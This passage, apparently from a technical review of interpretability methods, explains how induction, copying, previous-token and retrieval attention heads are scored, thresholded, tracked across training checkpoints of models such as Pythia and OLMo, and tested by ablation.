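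The previous-token score causes fewer problems, but papers compute it on different text. Olsson and colleagues average over every position in text from the training distribution, while Hoogland and colleagues use random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens and only the last row of the attention pattern. A head that attends to the previous token only within a word that spans several tokens would score well on natural text but badly on random tokens. Using a single row also adds noise. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) labelled heads in a 124-million-parameter model from the last position, then repeated the labelling at five positions. Seven of the nine previous-token heads kept their label at all five.

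### Measuring what a head copies

A head with a prefix-matching score of 0.9 may still write nothing useful about the token it attends to, so its OV circuit needs a separate score.

Olsson and colleagues run their copying test on 25 random tokens without a repeat. The program multiplies the vector that the head adds to the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final stream into logits. The result is the head's direct effect on each token's logit. The program then subtracts the mean effect, sets negative values to zero, and calculates what share of the remaining increase goes to the attended token.

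Suppose the increases are 3 for the attended token and 1 and 0 for two others. The attended token's share is then 3/4 = 0.75. Bansal and colleagues calculate the share in the same way, except that they first apply a softmax to the logits. They treat the token with the largest attention weight as the attended token and compare it only with tokens that the head could have attended to.

Olsson and colleagues report that their ratio runs from 0 to 0.5 before they rescale it to between −1 and 1. A plain share would run from 0 to 1, so their denominator seems to count the attended token twice. In the example, counting it twice gives 3/(3 + 4) = 0.43, which rescales to 0.71. On this reading, a score of zero means the attended token receives a third of the total increase. Copying scores from the two studies are therefore on different scales, and a threshold from one shouldn't be used for the other.

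Tigges and colleagues test for copying without using the head's attention pattern. They take the residual stream at a name, just after the first layer's MLP, and pass it through the head's OV matrix, the final normalization and the unembedding. This simulates a head that puts all its attention on the name. The copy score is the proportion of samples in which the same name is among the five highest logits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random ranking would put the name there one time in 10,000, so even their threshold of 10% is far above chance.

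Because this test uses ranks, it doesn't measure a head's strength, and a head whose output is too small to affect any prediction can still score 100%. The test also feeds every head the stream from the first layer, although a head in layer 20 normally receives something quite different. It doesn't show whether the head ever attends to names, so it is best read as a test of what the OV half would do if the head did.

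Olsson and colleagues checked their own copying score against another OV measure, which needs no text at all. They calculated the eigenvalues of the matrix that maps an attended token to its effects on the logits. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it doesn't turn, so a positive one means that tokens along that direction raise their own logits. The measure is

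sum of eigenvalues / sum of their absolute values

and it equals 1 when all of them are positive. It correlated well with the copying score in small models without MLPs. In larger models the stream reaching a late head is no longer a simple function of the token, and the measure becomes harder to interpret.

A more direct option is to measure copying during the induction task. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) pairs the prefix-matching score with the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token, calculated through W_O and the unembedding. This contribution reflects both prefix matching and copying, since a head that attends elsewhere contributes little. It excludes the head's effects through later layers.

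Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, include those indirect effects by patching. They take a head's output on a repeated random sequence and insert it into a run where the first half holds different tokens. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the token the head should copy. Across the heads of Llama-2-7b, this score correlated with prefix matching at *r* = 0.63, so prefix matching accounts for about 40% of the variation in copying. Like other patching methods, this one suits a few checkpoints better than all 154.

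Papers disagree about whether a copying score helps identify induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that prefix matching is enough, because Bansal and colleagues found some copying ability in nearly all heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them, found that for its purposes a probe based only on prefix matching did worse than one that also covered what the head writes. These findings are compatible, because if most heads copy a little, copying is a poor way to search for induction heads but can still rule out heads that attend to the right place and write something else. For tracking, it is worth plotting the two scores separately, since a head may develop prefix matching and copying at different checkpoints.

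### Raw scores, value weighting and selectivity

A raw attention score is easy to interpret, but it underrates heads that put most of their attention on the first token. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its attention on the first token, 0.15 on the induction target and 0.05 elsewhere. Its raw score is only 0.15, but if the first token's value vector is tiny, most of the head's output may come from the target.

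Feucht and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescaling the results to sum to one. If the value vector has length 0.2 at the first token and 2 everywhere else, the products are 0.16 for the first token, 0.30 for the target and 0.10 for the rest. Dividing by their sum, 0.56, gives the target a score of 0.54, up from 0.15.

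A drawback of value weighting is that a head's score can change during training even when its attention pattern doesn't. Suppose the first token's value vector shrinks from length 2 to 0.2 while the attention pattern stays the same. The weighted score climbs from 0.15 to 0.54 because what the head writes has changed. Plotting the raw score alongside the weighted one separates such changes from changes in attention. The length of the value vector also ignores W_O, which could shrink a long vector to almost nothing.

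Selectivity is a ratio instead. Xu defines it as

selectivity = attention to target / (1 / (*T* − *k*))

for *k* target positions in a text of *T* tokens. With one target in 256 tokens, the denominator is fixed at 1/255, so selectivity could never exceed 255. Yet Xu reports a previous-token head in Pythia 1B at 9.8 × 10⁷. The program must therefore divide by attention that it measured at other positions, as Xu does explicitly elsewhere in the same work. If the baseline is the mean over the other 255 positions, a head with attention *a* on the target has

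selectivity = *a* / ((1 − *a*) / 255) = 255*a* / (1 − *a*)

Xu uses a threshold of 50× to count a head as part of the induction circuit. Solving for *a* gives 50 / (255 + 50) = 0.164, or about 16% of the head's attention. The table lists the other thresholds, converted the same way.

| Selectivity, 256 tokens | Attention on target, measured baseline | Attention on target, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
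| 2× | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10× | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 30× | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| 50× | 16.4% | 19.6% |
| 100× | 28.2% | 39.2% |

"50 times more than elsewhere" is a fairly modest requirement, and the share of attention it represents depends on the length of the text. In a 2,048-token context, it requires only 2.4% of the head's attention.

The selectivity ratio exaggerates changes when attention to the target is already high. When a head's attention to its target goes from 90% to 99%, the ratio rises from 2,295× to about 25,000×. The result also depends on the order of averaging. If a head puts 10% on the target in one sequence and 90% in another, averaging the two ratios gives 1,162×, while averaging the attention first gives 255×. Raw scores are better for plotting curves, and selectivity is more useful for a yes-or-no screen.

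The precision problem also affects very sharp heads. At a score of 9.8 × 10⁷, the average weight on the other positions is at most about 1 × 10⁻⁸, but the smallest positive number in ordinary 16-bit precision is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The baseline can therefore round to zero at late checkpoints as well as early ones.

Whether a head passes the 50× screen can depend on whether the baseline includes the first token. The earlier head, with 0.80 of its attention on the first token and 0.15 on the target, has a selectivity of 45× and fails if the first token is included. If the first token is excluded, the remaining 0.05 is spread over 254 positions, so selectivity is 762× and the head passes. Excluding the first token therefore means that a growing sink can push a head over the threshold even if its attention to the target doesn't increase.

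### Setting a threshold from a null distribution

Some common rules for classifying heads don't work for tracking because some heads pass them at every checkpoint. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if it is above the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying. Seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three would pass by chance, and about as many would pass in a model with random weights. Tigges and colleagues use a similar relative rule in part of their IOI analysis, where a head needs an above-average induction or duplicate-token score. The average changes during training, so a head can cross it even if its own score stays the same.

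A null distribution gives a fixed reference for how large a score gets by chance. Xu computes induction selectivity with a randomly chosen position in place of the true target, repeats this 500 times, and takes the 99th percentile. A real score above that value would be unusual for an arbitrary position.

For tracking, this threshold needs to hold at every checkpoint. Xu tested that on Pythia 1B in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*:

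| Step | Null, 99th percentile | Null, maximum | Highest real score | Heads above 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 7.33 | 125.47 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1.86 | 256.15 | 177.59 | 33 |
| 20,000 | 2.08 | 74.16 | 192.35 | 33 |
| 80,000 | 1.45 | 767.51 | 152.02 | 43 |
| 143,000 | 1.98 | 482.27 | 181.60 | 33 |

The 99th percentile of null selectivity stays between 1.45 and 2.08, so one threshold can serve for the whole period. The maximum ranges from 7 to 767, which makes it useless as a threshold, and at three of the five checkpoints it is higher than the best real induction score. Xu attributes the high maximums to some heads concentrating on one position, which the random draw occasionally hits. A null selectivity of 767× means that about 75% of a head's attention is on the randomly drawn position, which fits this explanation.

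The evidence covers one model and starts at step 1,000, when a head already scored 125×. The null could behave differently before any heads have specialized, so a study of the first 1,000 steps should recalibrate for that period. Xu also recommends a general filter of 2×, but this is slightly below the 2.08 at step 20,000, so something like 2.5× would be safer.

The null threshold is low, at less than 1% of a head's attention. Xu uses it to choose which heads to examine further, and takes the stricter 50× threshold from ablation experiments. A 99th-percentile threshold lets through about one head in a hundred by chance. At a single checkpoint, that is roughly one of Pythia 1B's 128 heads, compared with the 20 to 43 that passed. Over all 154 checkpoints, it is nearly 200 chance crossings. Requiring a head to pass at two neighbouring checkpoints would remove many of these, but not those caused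 by a lasting quirk of the head.

The random-position null also doesn't rule out false positives from heads that attend by distance alone. These heads can score well when the block length is fixed, because the prefix-matching target is always the same distance back. A useful control is to replace the second copy with new random tokens and measure the same attention entries, since any remaining score comes from position. Varying the block length, as Bansal and colleagues do, also reduces the score a head can get from distance alone.

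### What to hold fixed across checkpoints

The test sequences should be identical at every checkpoint, so that a change in a score comes from the weights and not from different sequences. Xu generates them all from a single random seed, 42. Saving the token IDs to a file is safer than saving the seed, because a different software version may generate different tokens from the same seed. A researcher can rescore a few checkpoints on a second set of sequences to see how much the scores depend on the set chosen.

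The choice of tokens matters early in training, when rare tokens may have appeared only a few times or not at all. Bansal and colleagues exclude the most common 4% and the least common 4% of the vocabulary. Feucht and colleagues shuffle the tokens of real documents, which avoids tokens that rarely appeared in training. Either method works if it stays the same across checkpoints.

The input must include the start token at every checkpoint or at none. Olsson and colleagues left it out of their copying test by mistake, and warned that without it, some heads that match prefixes on real text get abnormally low scores on the test sequences. Software libraries differ in whether they add the token automatically, so the token IDs that reach the model are worth checking. The selectivity baseline should also treat the first token the same way throughout.

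Copying scores need a fixed rule for the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by its size before the unembedding. That size can change during training, so if the scoring skips the normalization, the same head output can appear to have a constant effect on the logits while its real effect shrinks.

Thresholds should stay fixed too, even if the first choice was somewhat arbitrary. Tigges and colleagues argue this for their own thresholds, because applying one rule at every checkpoint at least makes the checkpoints comparable.

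Some programs give each head a single label, for whichever pattern has the highest selectivity. In Pythia 410M, Xu found a head with a selectivity of 287× for the first token and 124× for the induction target. These programs would label it an attention sink, hiding an induction score well above 50×. Over training, such a head's label could switch from "induction" to "sink" only because its first-token score overtook its induction score. Keeping all the scores for every head, and applying each threshold separately, avoids recording a change of role that didn't happen.

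## What head-score curves show about when heads form and fade

Scoring every head at every checkpoint produces a table with one row per head and one column per checkpoint. A researcher has to reduce this table to a single curve to get a formation date, and the choice of curve can change the date by billions of tokens.

### Four summaries of one table

The invented prefix-matching scores below belong to four heads in one model. Scores above a threshold of 0.4 are in bold.

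| Head | 1B tokens | 2B | 4B | 8B | 16B | 300B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | **0.45** | **0.80** | **0.70** | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.02 | 0.10 | **0.50** | **0.75** | **0.80** | **0.85** |
| R | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 | **0.45** | **0.70** | **0.90** |
| S | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Heads above 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of scores | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 2.25 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

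The first head crosses the threshold at 2 billion tokens. The sum passes half its final value at 4 billion. The number of heads above the threshold peaks at 8 billion, which is also when R, the strongest head in the finished model, first crosses. So one could reasonably say that induction heads formed at 2, 4 or 8 billion tokens, depending on the measure.

The first crossing is closest to the moment when the model could first do induction, but it depends on a single head, and noise can easily shift it. The count is steadier but doesn't show when one head replaces another. Two heads pass at 4 billion tokens and two pass at 300 billion, but only Q passes at both. A curve of the top score also hides these changes. It stays between 0.75 and 0.90 from 4 billion tokens onward, even though three different heads have the top score at different times.

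The sum includes heads like S that never reach the threshold. In a real model, it also includes each head's chance score, which is 0.014 for a 50-token block. The scores of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads therefore add up to about 14 before any of them does induction. Subtracting the chance score from each head's score before summing makes the total much more useful.

Many studies pick out the heads that pass in the finished model, then plot those heads' earlier scores. In the example, this method follows Q and R, so it dates induction to 4 billion tokens and misses P, the head that did the job first. Screening all the heads again at each checkpoint finds P and requires no extra forward passes.

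### The window in which induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads form in a short, early window of training. They tracked 34 models, with one training run each. Their small models had one to six layers and 200 snapshots over 10 billion tokens. Their full-scale models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters and 14 or 15 snapshots each.

In models with more than one layer, prefix-matching scores rose abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or between 1 and 3 billion in the small models. Prediction from context improved over the same period. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the difference between the model's loss (its average prediction error) on the 50th token of a text and on the 500th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives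 the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

The window also showed up in the training loss curve as a bump, a short stretch where the loss fell faster than it had just before. Everywhere else on the curve, the loss fell more and more slowly. One-layer models, which never formed induction heads, had no bump.

The evidence for a sharp change is much stronger in the small models than in the full-scale ones. The full-scale snapshots come at steps that double each time, so the smaller full-scale models have consecutive snapshots at 2.15, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only the second falls inside the window. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that two changes coinciding is weaker evidence when there are only 15 points in time.

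They also looked for outside causes. No scheduled change in the training settings lined up with the window, although the small models' learning-rate warmup, which lasted until 1.5 billion tokens, overlapped with it. Small models trained only on books showed the same pattern.

A prefix-matching curve can also overstate the number of induction heads. Some heads in the full-scale models with more than 16 layers scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores, so they lowered the probability of the token they attended to.

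### Previous-token heads come first

An induction head relies on a previous-token head's output, so the previous-token head should form first. Hoogland and colleagues saw this order in a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs.

| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and some first-layer heads began attending more to the previous token |
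| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token scores rose in the two first-layer heads that later served the induction circuit |
| 8,500–17,000 | Those scores kept rising, prefix-matching scores rose in two second-layer heads, and prediction from context improved |

Hoogland and colleagues set these boundaries using the local learning coefficient rather than the head scores. The coefficient estimates how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss, and they placed a boundary wherever its curve levelled off. They then checked what else had changed. Other training seeds gave similar stages.

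Even earlier, between steps 900 and 6,500, measurements of the weights showed the circuit's future first-layer heads starting to write into the part of the residual stream that its future second-layer heads read from. Prefix-matching scores had not yet changed, so a change in an attention score marks a fairly late step in the circuit's formation.

Summary counts can reverse the apparent order in which types of head form. In OLMo 1B, Xu first finds at least three induction heads at 23 billion tokens, and at least 30 previous-token heads at 117 billion. But a circuit may need only one previous-token head, so these dates don't show that induction heads came first. Comparing the particular heads that feed each other would test the order.

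### Predicting the start of the rise

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula for when induction heads start to form. The study covers 35 models: 29 small GPT-2-style models trained for it and six Pythia models with 70M to 6.9B parameters. Most of the small models differed in batch size *B* (sequences per step) or context size *C* (tokens per sequence).

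The study dated head formation in each run by fitting three straight segments (a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau) to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and taking the point where the first two meet. This gives an earlier date than a threshold crossing. For example, if a score stays near zero until 0.8 billion tokens and then climbs steadily to 0.8 at 3 billion, this method gives a date of 0.8 billion tokens, while a threshold of 0.4 gives 1.9 billion.

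The fitted formula is

steps at onset = e^13.26 × *B*^(−0.37) × *C*^(−0.62)

and multiplying by *B* × *C* converts it to tokens:

tokens at onset = e^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%, so timing from one training run doesn't transfer to a run with a different batch size, whether measured in steps or tokens. Model size had no measurable effect.

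For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues found a later date, about 2 billion tokens, but the two are compatible if the formula gives the start of the rise and their date is when the heads became clearly visible. Xu's scores for the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B fit this reading. Its selectivity was 0.2× at 0.54 billion tokens and 3.9× at 1.07 billion, so it had only just started to rise.

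Predicted and observed token counts correlate at *r* = 0.986, but this overstates the formula's precision because both counts contain the factor *B* × *C*, which varies from about 500 to 2 million across the models. The counts would correlate strongly even if the step predictions were mediocre. The formula still did well on a fairer test, explaining between 77% and 93% of the variation in steps for models left out of the fit.

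Olsson and colleagues trained their small models with contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per step. The formula predicts an onset near 0.4 billion tokens for these settings, but the observed window was 1 to 3 billion. Part of the gap may come from the different definition of the onset date or from the slow ramp in the learning rate. Olsson and colleagues also raise the possibility that very long contexts delay induction heads by making the right token harder to find, in which case the formula would hold only for shorter contexts.

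More repeated two-token sequences in the training text made the score rise more steeply and end higher, but had no clear effect on when the rise began. So a head trained on less repetitive text might start forming at the same time but cross a fixed threshold later. Reporting both times would distinguish a late start from a slow rise.

### Induction heads and attention sinks in three 1B models

Xu tracked both induction heads and attention sinks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The test sequences contain one random pair A B, some filler and a second A. A head counts as an induction head if its selectivity for B is at least 50×, and as a sink if it is most selective for the first token and that selectivity is at least 30×. Xu describes ten checkpoints per model but lists nine each for Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and eight for OLMoE.

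| First checkpoint with | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads | 6B tokens | 23B | 20B |
| Two-thirds of the final induction heads | 6B | 10B | 41B |
| All of the final induction heads | 80B | 3,048B | 1,677B |
| Sinks making up 10% of heads | 6B | 264B | 41B |
| Sinks making up 50% of heads | 300B | 264B | 419B |

These dates are upper limits, and some are loose. Pythia's date of 6 billion tokens comes from the checkpoint schedule that skips from step 512 to step 3,000, but two other results in Xu's paper suggest earlier dates for the model's first induction head. In the test of the noise threshold, a head had already reached 125× at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. In the count of final heads that had appeared, one of Pythia's three was above the threshold at 0.5 billion tokens.

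OLMo 1B used about as many tokens per step as Pythia, so the formula predicts that induction began before 1 billion tokens, earlier than the first public OLMo checkpoint. The figure of 23 billion tokens marks when a third head passed a strict threshold, and it isn't evidence that induction started ten times later in OLMo.

Xu's main conclusion is that induction heads and attention sinks form in separate transitions, with sinks forming after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens in the two Ai2 models. The separation is clear in OLMo 1B, where only 7% of heads were sinks at 117 billion tokens. In OLMoE, the size of the gap depends on the milestone chosen for sinks. Half the heads were sinks after 21 times as many tokens as the first three induction heads took to appear, but 10% were sinks after only twice as many. OLMoE also had some sinks alongside its induction heads at its first checkpoint,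 so the evidence from that model supports only the weaker claim that sinks spread later, not that they started later.

Sinks did not spread upward from the bottom of the network. No head in the first two layers became a sink at any checkpoint in any of the three models. In Pythia 1B, the earliest sinks appeared in layers 6 to 14, counting from zero, and layers 2 and 3 never developed any. It is less certain when individual sinks formed. Xu reports OLMo's first sink at 10 billion tokens in one passage, but no sinks through 52 billion in another.

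Xu also compares the models to separate the effects of training text and architecture. Sinks spread suddenly in OLMo 1B and gradually in OLMoE, and Xu attributes this to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design because both models trained on the same corpus, DCLM. The claim that they share a corpus needs checking against Ai2's model cards, because Ai2 also built another corpus, Dolma, for the OLMo project. The comparison between Pythia and OLMo doesn't isolate the effect of training text, because OLMo 1B has twice as many heads and trained for ten times as long.

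### How much the induction circuit changed

The heads in these circuits changed considerably after formation. When Xu screened every head afresh at each checkpoint, the heads that passed at formation had a Jaccard similarity with the final ones of only 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE. Tracing the final heads backward makes the circuits look settled early, because two-thirds of the final induction heads were in place within the first 0.3% to 2% of training.

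Some of the strongest early heads lost the pattern almost completely. In OLMoE, the two best induction heads at formation were L7H15 (layer 7, head 15), which fell from 165× to 3×, and L6H1, which fell from 156× to 1×. In Pythia 1B, L5H7 was nearly the strongest head at formation, at 164×, and declined to about the 50× threshold. Other heads became strong only later. Pythia's L7H0 was absent at formation and finished at 113×, while OLMoE's L9H8 climbed from 25× to 165×.

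The Jaccard figures themselves are fragile because the circuits are so small. Xu's other counts suggest these sets:

| Model | Heads at formation | Final heads | In both | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

If L5H7 had finished slightly above the threshold in Pythia, the final circuit would have four heads, three of them from formation, and the Jaccard similarity would be 3/6, or 0.5. Xu reports values between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30× to 100×. The actual overlap of two heads is still far above chance, since random sets of five and three heads from Pythia 1B's 128 would share about 0.12 heads on average. The falls from above 150× to 3× or less are better evidence of turnover than the Jaccard figures, because those heads would drop out of the circuit at any reasonable threshold.

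Xu's figures for OLMo are not fully consistent. Xu says that heads only joined the circuit and none dropped out. But OLMo had at least three induction heads at 23 billion tokens, and one of its final three, L12H8, passed the threshold only at the last checkpoint, at 56×. At least one of the earlier heads must therefore have fallen below the threshold. Comparing only the formation and final sets would miss a head that passed after formation and fell back before the last checkpoint. Xu also dates formation to about 10 billion tokens. Two of the three final heads had already passed by then, so with no dropouts the overlap between the two sets would be 2/3. The reported 1/3 fits the checkpoint at 2 billion tokens better.

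Larger groups of heads give steadier figures. OLMoE had 37 heads that mostly attended to the current token when that group first appeared, and 44 at the end of training. Although the group grew by only seven, 22 heads had left and 29 had joined, for a Jaccard similarity of 15/66, or 0.23. By contrast, under the stricter 50× threshold, the number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, 11 to 202 in OLMo and 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and Xu found no sink that later stopped being one.

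Each of the three models comes from a single training run. Turnover in all three is some evidence that it's common, but with another seed, different heads would probably fade and join, and the amount of turnover might also differ.

### The participation ratio as an early signal

Xu also looked for a sign that a head is about to specialize. For each head, the outputs at the second A in all 2,000 test sequences form a matrix with one row per sequence. Its singular values σ measure how much of the output lies along each independent direction. Xu's participation ratio is

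PR = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

This is roughly the number of directions the head's output uses. If the output is spread equally over four directions, PR is 4. If 90% of it lies along one direction and 10% along another, PR is 1.4. Participation ratio more often means 1/Σ *p*ᵢ², which gives 1.2 in the second case, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

The strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, L4H4, shows why the measure looked promising:

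| Tokens | PR | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | 2.6 | 1.0× |
| 0.54B | 27.4 | 0.2× |
| 1.07B | 13.2 | 3.9× |
| 6.29B | 48.1 | 171.8× |
| 300B | 28.3 | 181.6× |

PR jumped before the head began attending to the induction target, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly how long before. PR rose somewhere between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and selectivity crossed 50× between 1.07 and 6.29 billion, so the two token counts could differ by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 47. Xu reports a factor of 12, which compares the upper ends of those ranges.

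Xu found PR elevated at or before the selectivity threshold crossing in all ten final induction heads across the three models. This test is generous because it doesn't require PR to be elevated first. Two of OLMoE's four final heads seem to have passed the threshold at the model's first public checkpoint, so there is no earlier checkpoint that could show whether PR was elevated before the crossing.

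The signal isn't specific to induction either. It also rose two to four checkpoints before sinks formed, and when Xu ranked heads by their total PR over training, sinks and general-purpose heads in the first two layers ranked above the induction heads. It's reasonable to score more checkpoints near a jump in PR, but the jump doesn't identify what the head is learning to do.

### Whether the faded heads still mattered

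A head can lose its induction pattern and still contribute to induction in another way. To test this, Xu set groups of heads to zero and measured the change in accuracy, the share of test sequences on which the model's top prediction was the correct B. The *z* column gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the final effect and the effect of removing random heads from the same layers. A strongly negative value means the heads mattered for induction.

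| Heads removed | What became of them | Change at formation | Change at end | *z* at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, three faded heads | Sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia, final circuit | Induction heads at the end | not reported | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE, L10H2 | Sink | not reported | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE, L6H1 | Duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE, L3H15 | Duplicate-token head throughout | not reported | −3.2 | −5.6 |

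The clearest example is in Pythia, where three heads mattered a great deal when they formed but had no measurable effect by the end of training, after all three had become attention sinks. One of them, L5H7, still had a selectivity of around 50× and put about 16% of its attention on the right token, so a head can attend to the right token this much without visibly affecting the answer.

In OLMoE, by contrast, removing L6H1 still did damage after its induction selectivity had fallen to 1×. By then it was a duplicate-token head, with a selectivity of 226× for the current token's earlier occurrence. Removing L3H15, which was never an induction head, did about as much damage. Xu concludes that heads leave the circuit when they become sinks but change roles within it when they become duplicate-token heads.

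OLMoE adds little evidence about the sinks. L10H2 peaked at a selectivity of only 59×, compared with 156× for L6H1, and Xu doesn't report the effect of removing it alone at formation. It may never have contributed much, in which case its lack of effect at the end isn't evidence that becoming a sink made it stop contributing.

Xu explains the duplicate-token result by saying that finding the earlier A is a step in induction. That is true of the alternative circuit in GPT-2, which needs positional information in the residual stream, but in the usual circuit the induction head attends directly to B. The ablations are decent evidence that OLMoE's duplicate-token heads help with this task, but how they help is unknown. Path patching from those heads to the induction heads would be a sensible next test.

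Another problem is that the finished models are bad at the task. Their accuracy on the synthetic sequences is only 4% to 5%, so a drop of 3.1 points removes most of it. Xu warns that a single random control can change the result by several points. Comparing against 4 to 8 random controls helps, but a standard deviation estimated from so few draws is rough.

Accuracy must also have been higher earlier, since removing heads can't lower it by 10.2 points unless it was at least that high to begin with. So performance on this test fell by half or more during training. That fits poorly with Xu's view that induction ability stays stable while the heads behind it change. The models may have become less likely to continue patterns in random text while remaining good at induction on ordinary text. Repeating the ablations on natural repeated phrases, where accuracy should be higher, would help settle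 this.

### Retrieval heads in OLMo 2

The most abrupt late change in a published head count appears in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026). Bayram counted retrieval heads, which copy a needed fact from far back in a text, at 45 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. The test hides a random passphrase in a long passage from a book and then asks for it. A head counts if, at the point where the answer should begin, its largest attention weight falls on the passphrase in more than 10% of samples.

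The count stayed near 100 until about 2,014 billion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold, to between 300 and 449. Bayram dated the rise to when the count crossed the midpoint between its low and high levels, so a single dip to 112 heads at step 700,000 did not affect the date. Using the largest jump between checkpoints would have dated the rise to the recovery from that dip. The checkpoints are 20,000 steps, or 84 billion tokens, apart, so the "abrupt" rise could still have been spread over tens of billions of tokens.

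About 100 retrieval heads already existed at the first checkpoint, at 84 billion tokens, so the checkpoints don't cover their formation. Bayram concludes that retrieval heads form late in training, but the late rise added to this existing group.

Bayram found only 81 to 95 retrieval heads in the finished model, far fewer than at the late checkpoints, and gives no reason for the difference. The finished OLMo 2 model had a further stage of training after these checkpoints, which could have changed the count. The 10% threshold could also exaggerate small shifts, because if a few hundred heads score near it, a slight change in attention would move them all across it together. The early count, the dip and the finished model's count are all close to 100, so it would also be worth ruling out a difference in how the checkpoints were loaded or scored. An easy way to find out which explanation is right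 would be to plot the sum of the scores beside the count, and to rescore the finished model together with a few checkpoints on each side of the jump.

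## Testing by ablation whether high-scoring heads do the work

A high score means a head has a certain attention pattern, or that its output would favour a certain token. To find out whether the model relies on the head, researchers remove it and measure how much worse the model performs. The result depends on how they remove the head, which other heads they remove for comparison, and how they measure performance. Early checkpoints are harder to test, because removing a head can't do much harm to performance on a task the model can't yet do.

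### The procedure

For one checkpoint and one group of heads, the test runs as follows:

1. Divide the test inputs in two. Choose the heads on one half and measure the effect of removing them on the other.
2. Run the intact model and record the loss, the accuracy and the target logit, which is the logit of the correct next token.
3. Remove the chosen heads together and record the same measures.
4. Draw random groups with the same number of heads in each layer, excluding the chosen heads, and remove each group in the same way.
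5. Compare the effect of the chosen heads with the effects of the random groups.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. In most code, a layer places its heads' outputs side by side and multiplies them by one large matrix, the output projection, which mixes them together. The program has to zero a head's slice before this multiplication:

```
# runs on the input to the output projection; d = width of one head
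x[..., h*d : (h+1)*d] = 0
```

Zeroing the same slice after the projection removes a mixture of every head's output. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing program and compared the faulty and corrected versions on GPT-2 small. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the two versions had a correlation of only 0.06, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. Huang's code includes a test that catches the error by checking that only the requested slice changes and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly.

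The split in step 1 guards against picking heads that looked important by luck. Huang used 200 prompts that list four words and then repeat the first three, and chose heads on half of them. The ranking of heads hardly changed on the other half (a rank correlation of 0.97), so luck played little part in this case. Luck could matter more at an early checkpoint, where the effects are small and noisy.

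Control heads should come from the same layers as the heads under study because some layers are more sensitive to ablation than others. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) removed random groups of 25 heads from Pythia-160m. Removing groups matched by layer to the heads under study reduced the model's ability to exploit repeated text by 27%, while removing unmatched groups reduced it by 7%. Using the unmatched groups as controls would have exaggerated the importance of the heads under study.

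It also helps to remove every head in the affected layers, which gives an upper limit. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu tested four first-layer heads in a 51-million-parameter model trained to recall a code word:

| Heads removed | Recall accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| The four chosen heads | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four other first-layer heads | 84.7% | 1.80 |
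| All 16 first-layer heads | 12.9% | 3.96 |

The four heads account for nearly all of the layer's contribution to recall but little of its contribution to ordinary prediction. Removing them only one at a time would have shown a smaller effect, since the four separate drops add up to 37 points, compared with 69 when Xu removed the heads together.

The number of random control groups limits the strength of the evidence. If removing the chosen heads does more damage than removing any of *B* random groups, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.17 for five groups, 0.05 for 19 and 0.01 for 99. Huang avoided extra runs by measuring each head's effect once and averaging those effects over 1,000 random groups of five. The whole analysis took 199 seconds on a laptop processor, so repeating it at 154 checkpoints of a similar model would take about eight and a half hours. This method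 can't replace removing the heads together, because adding up single-head effects misses any interaction between them.

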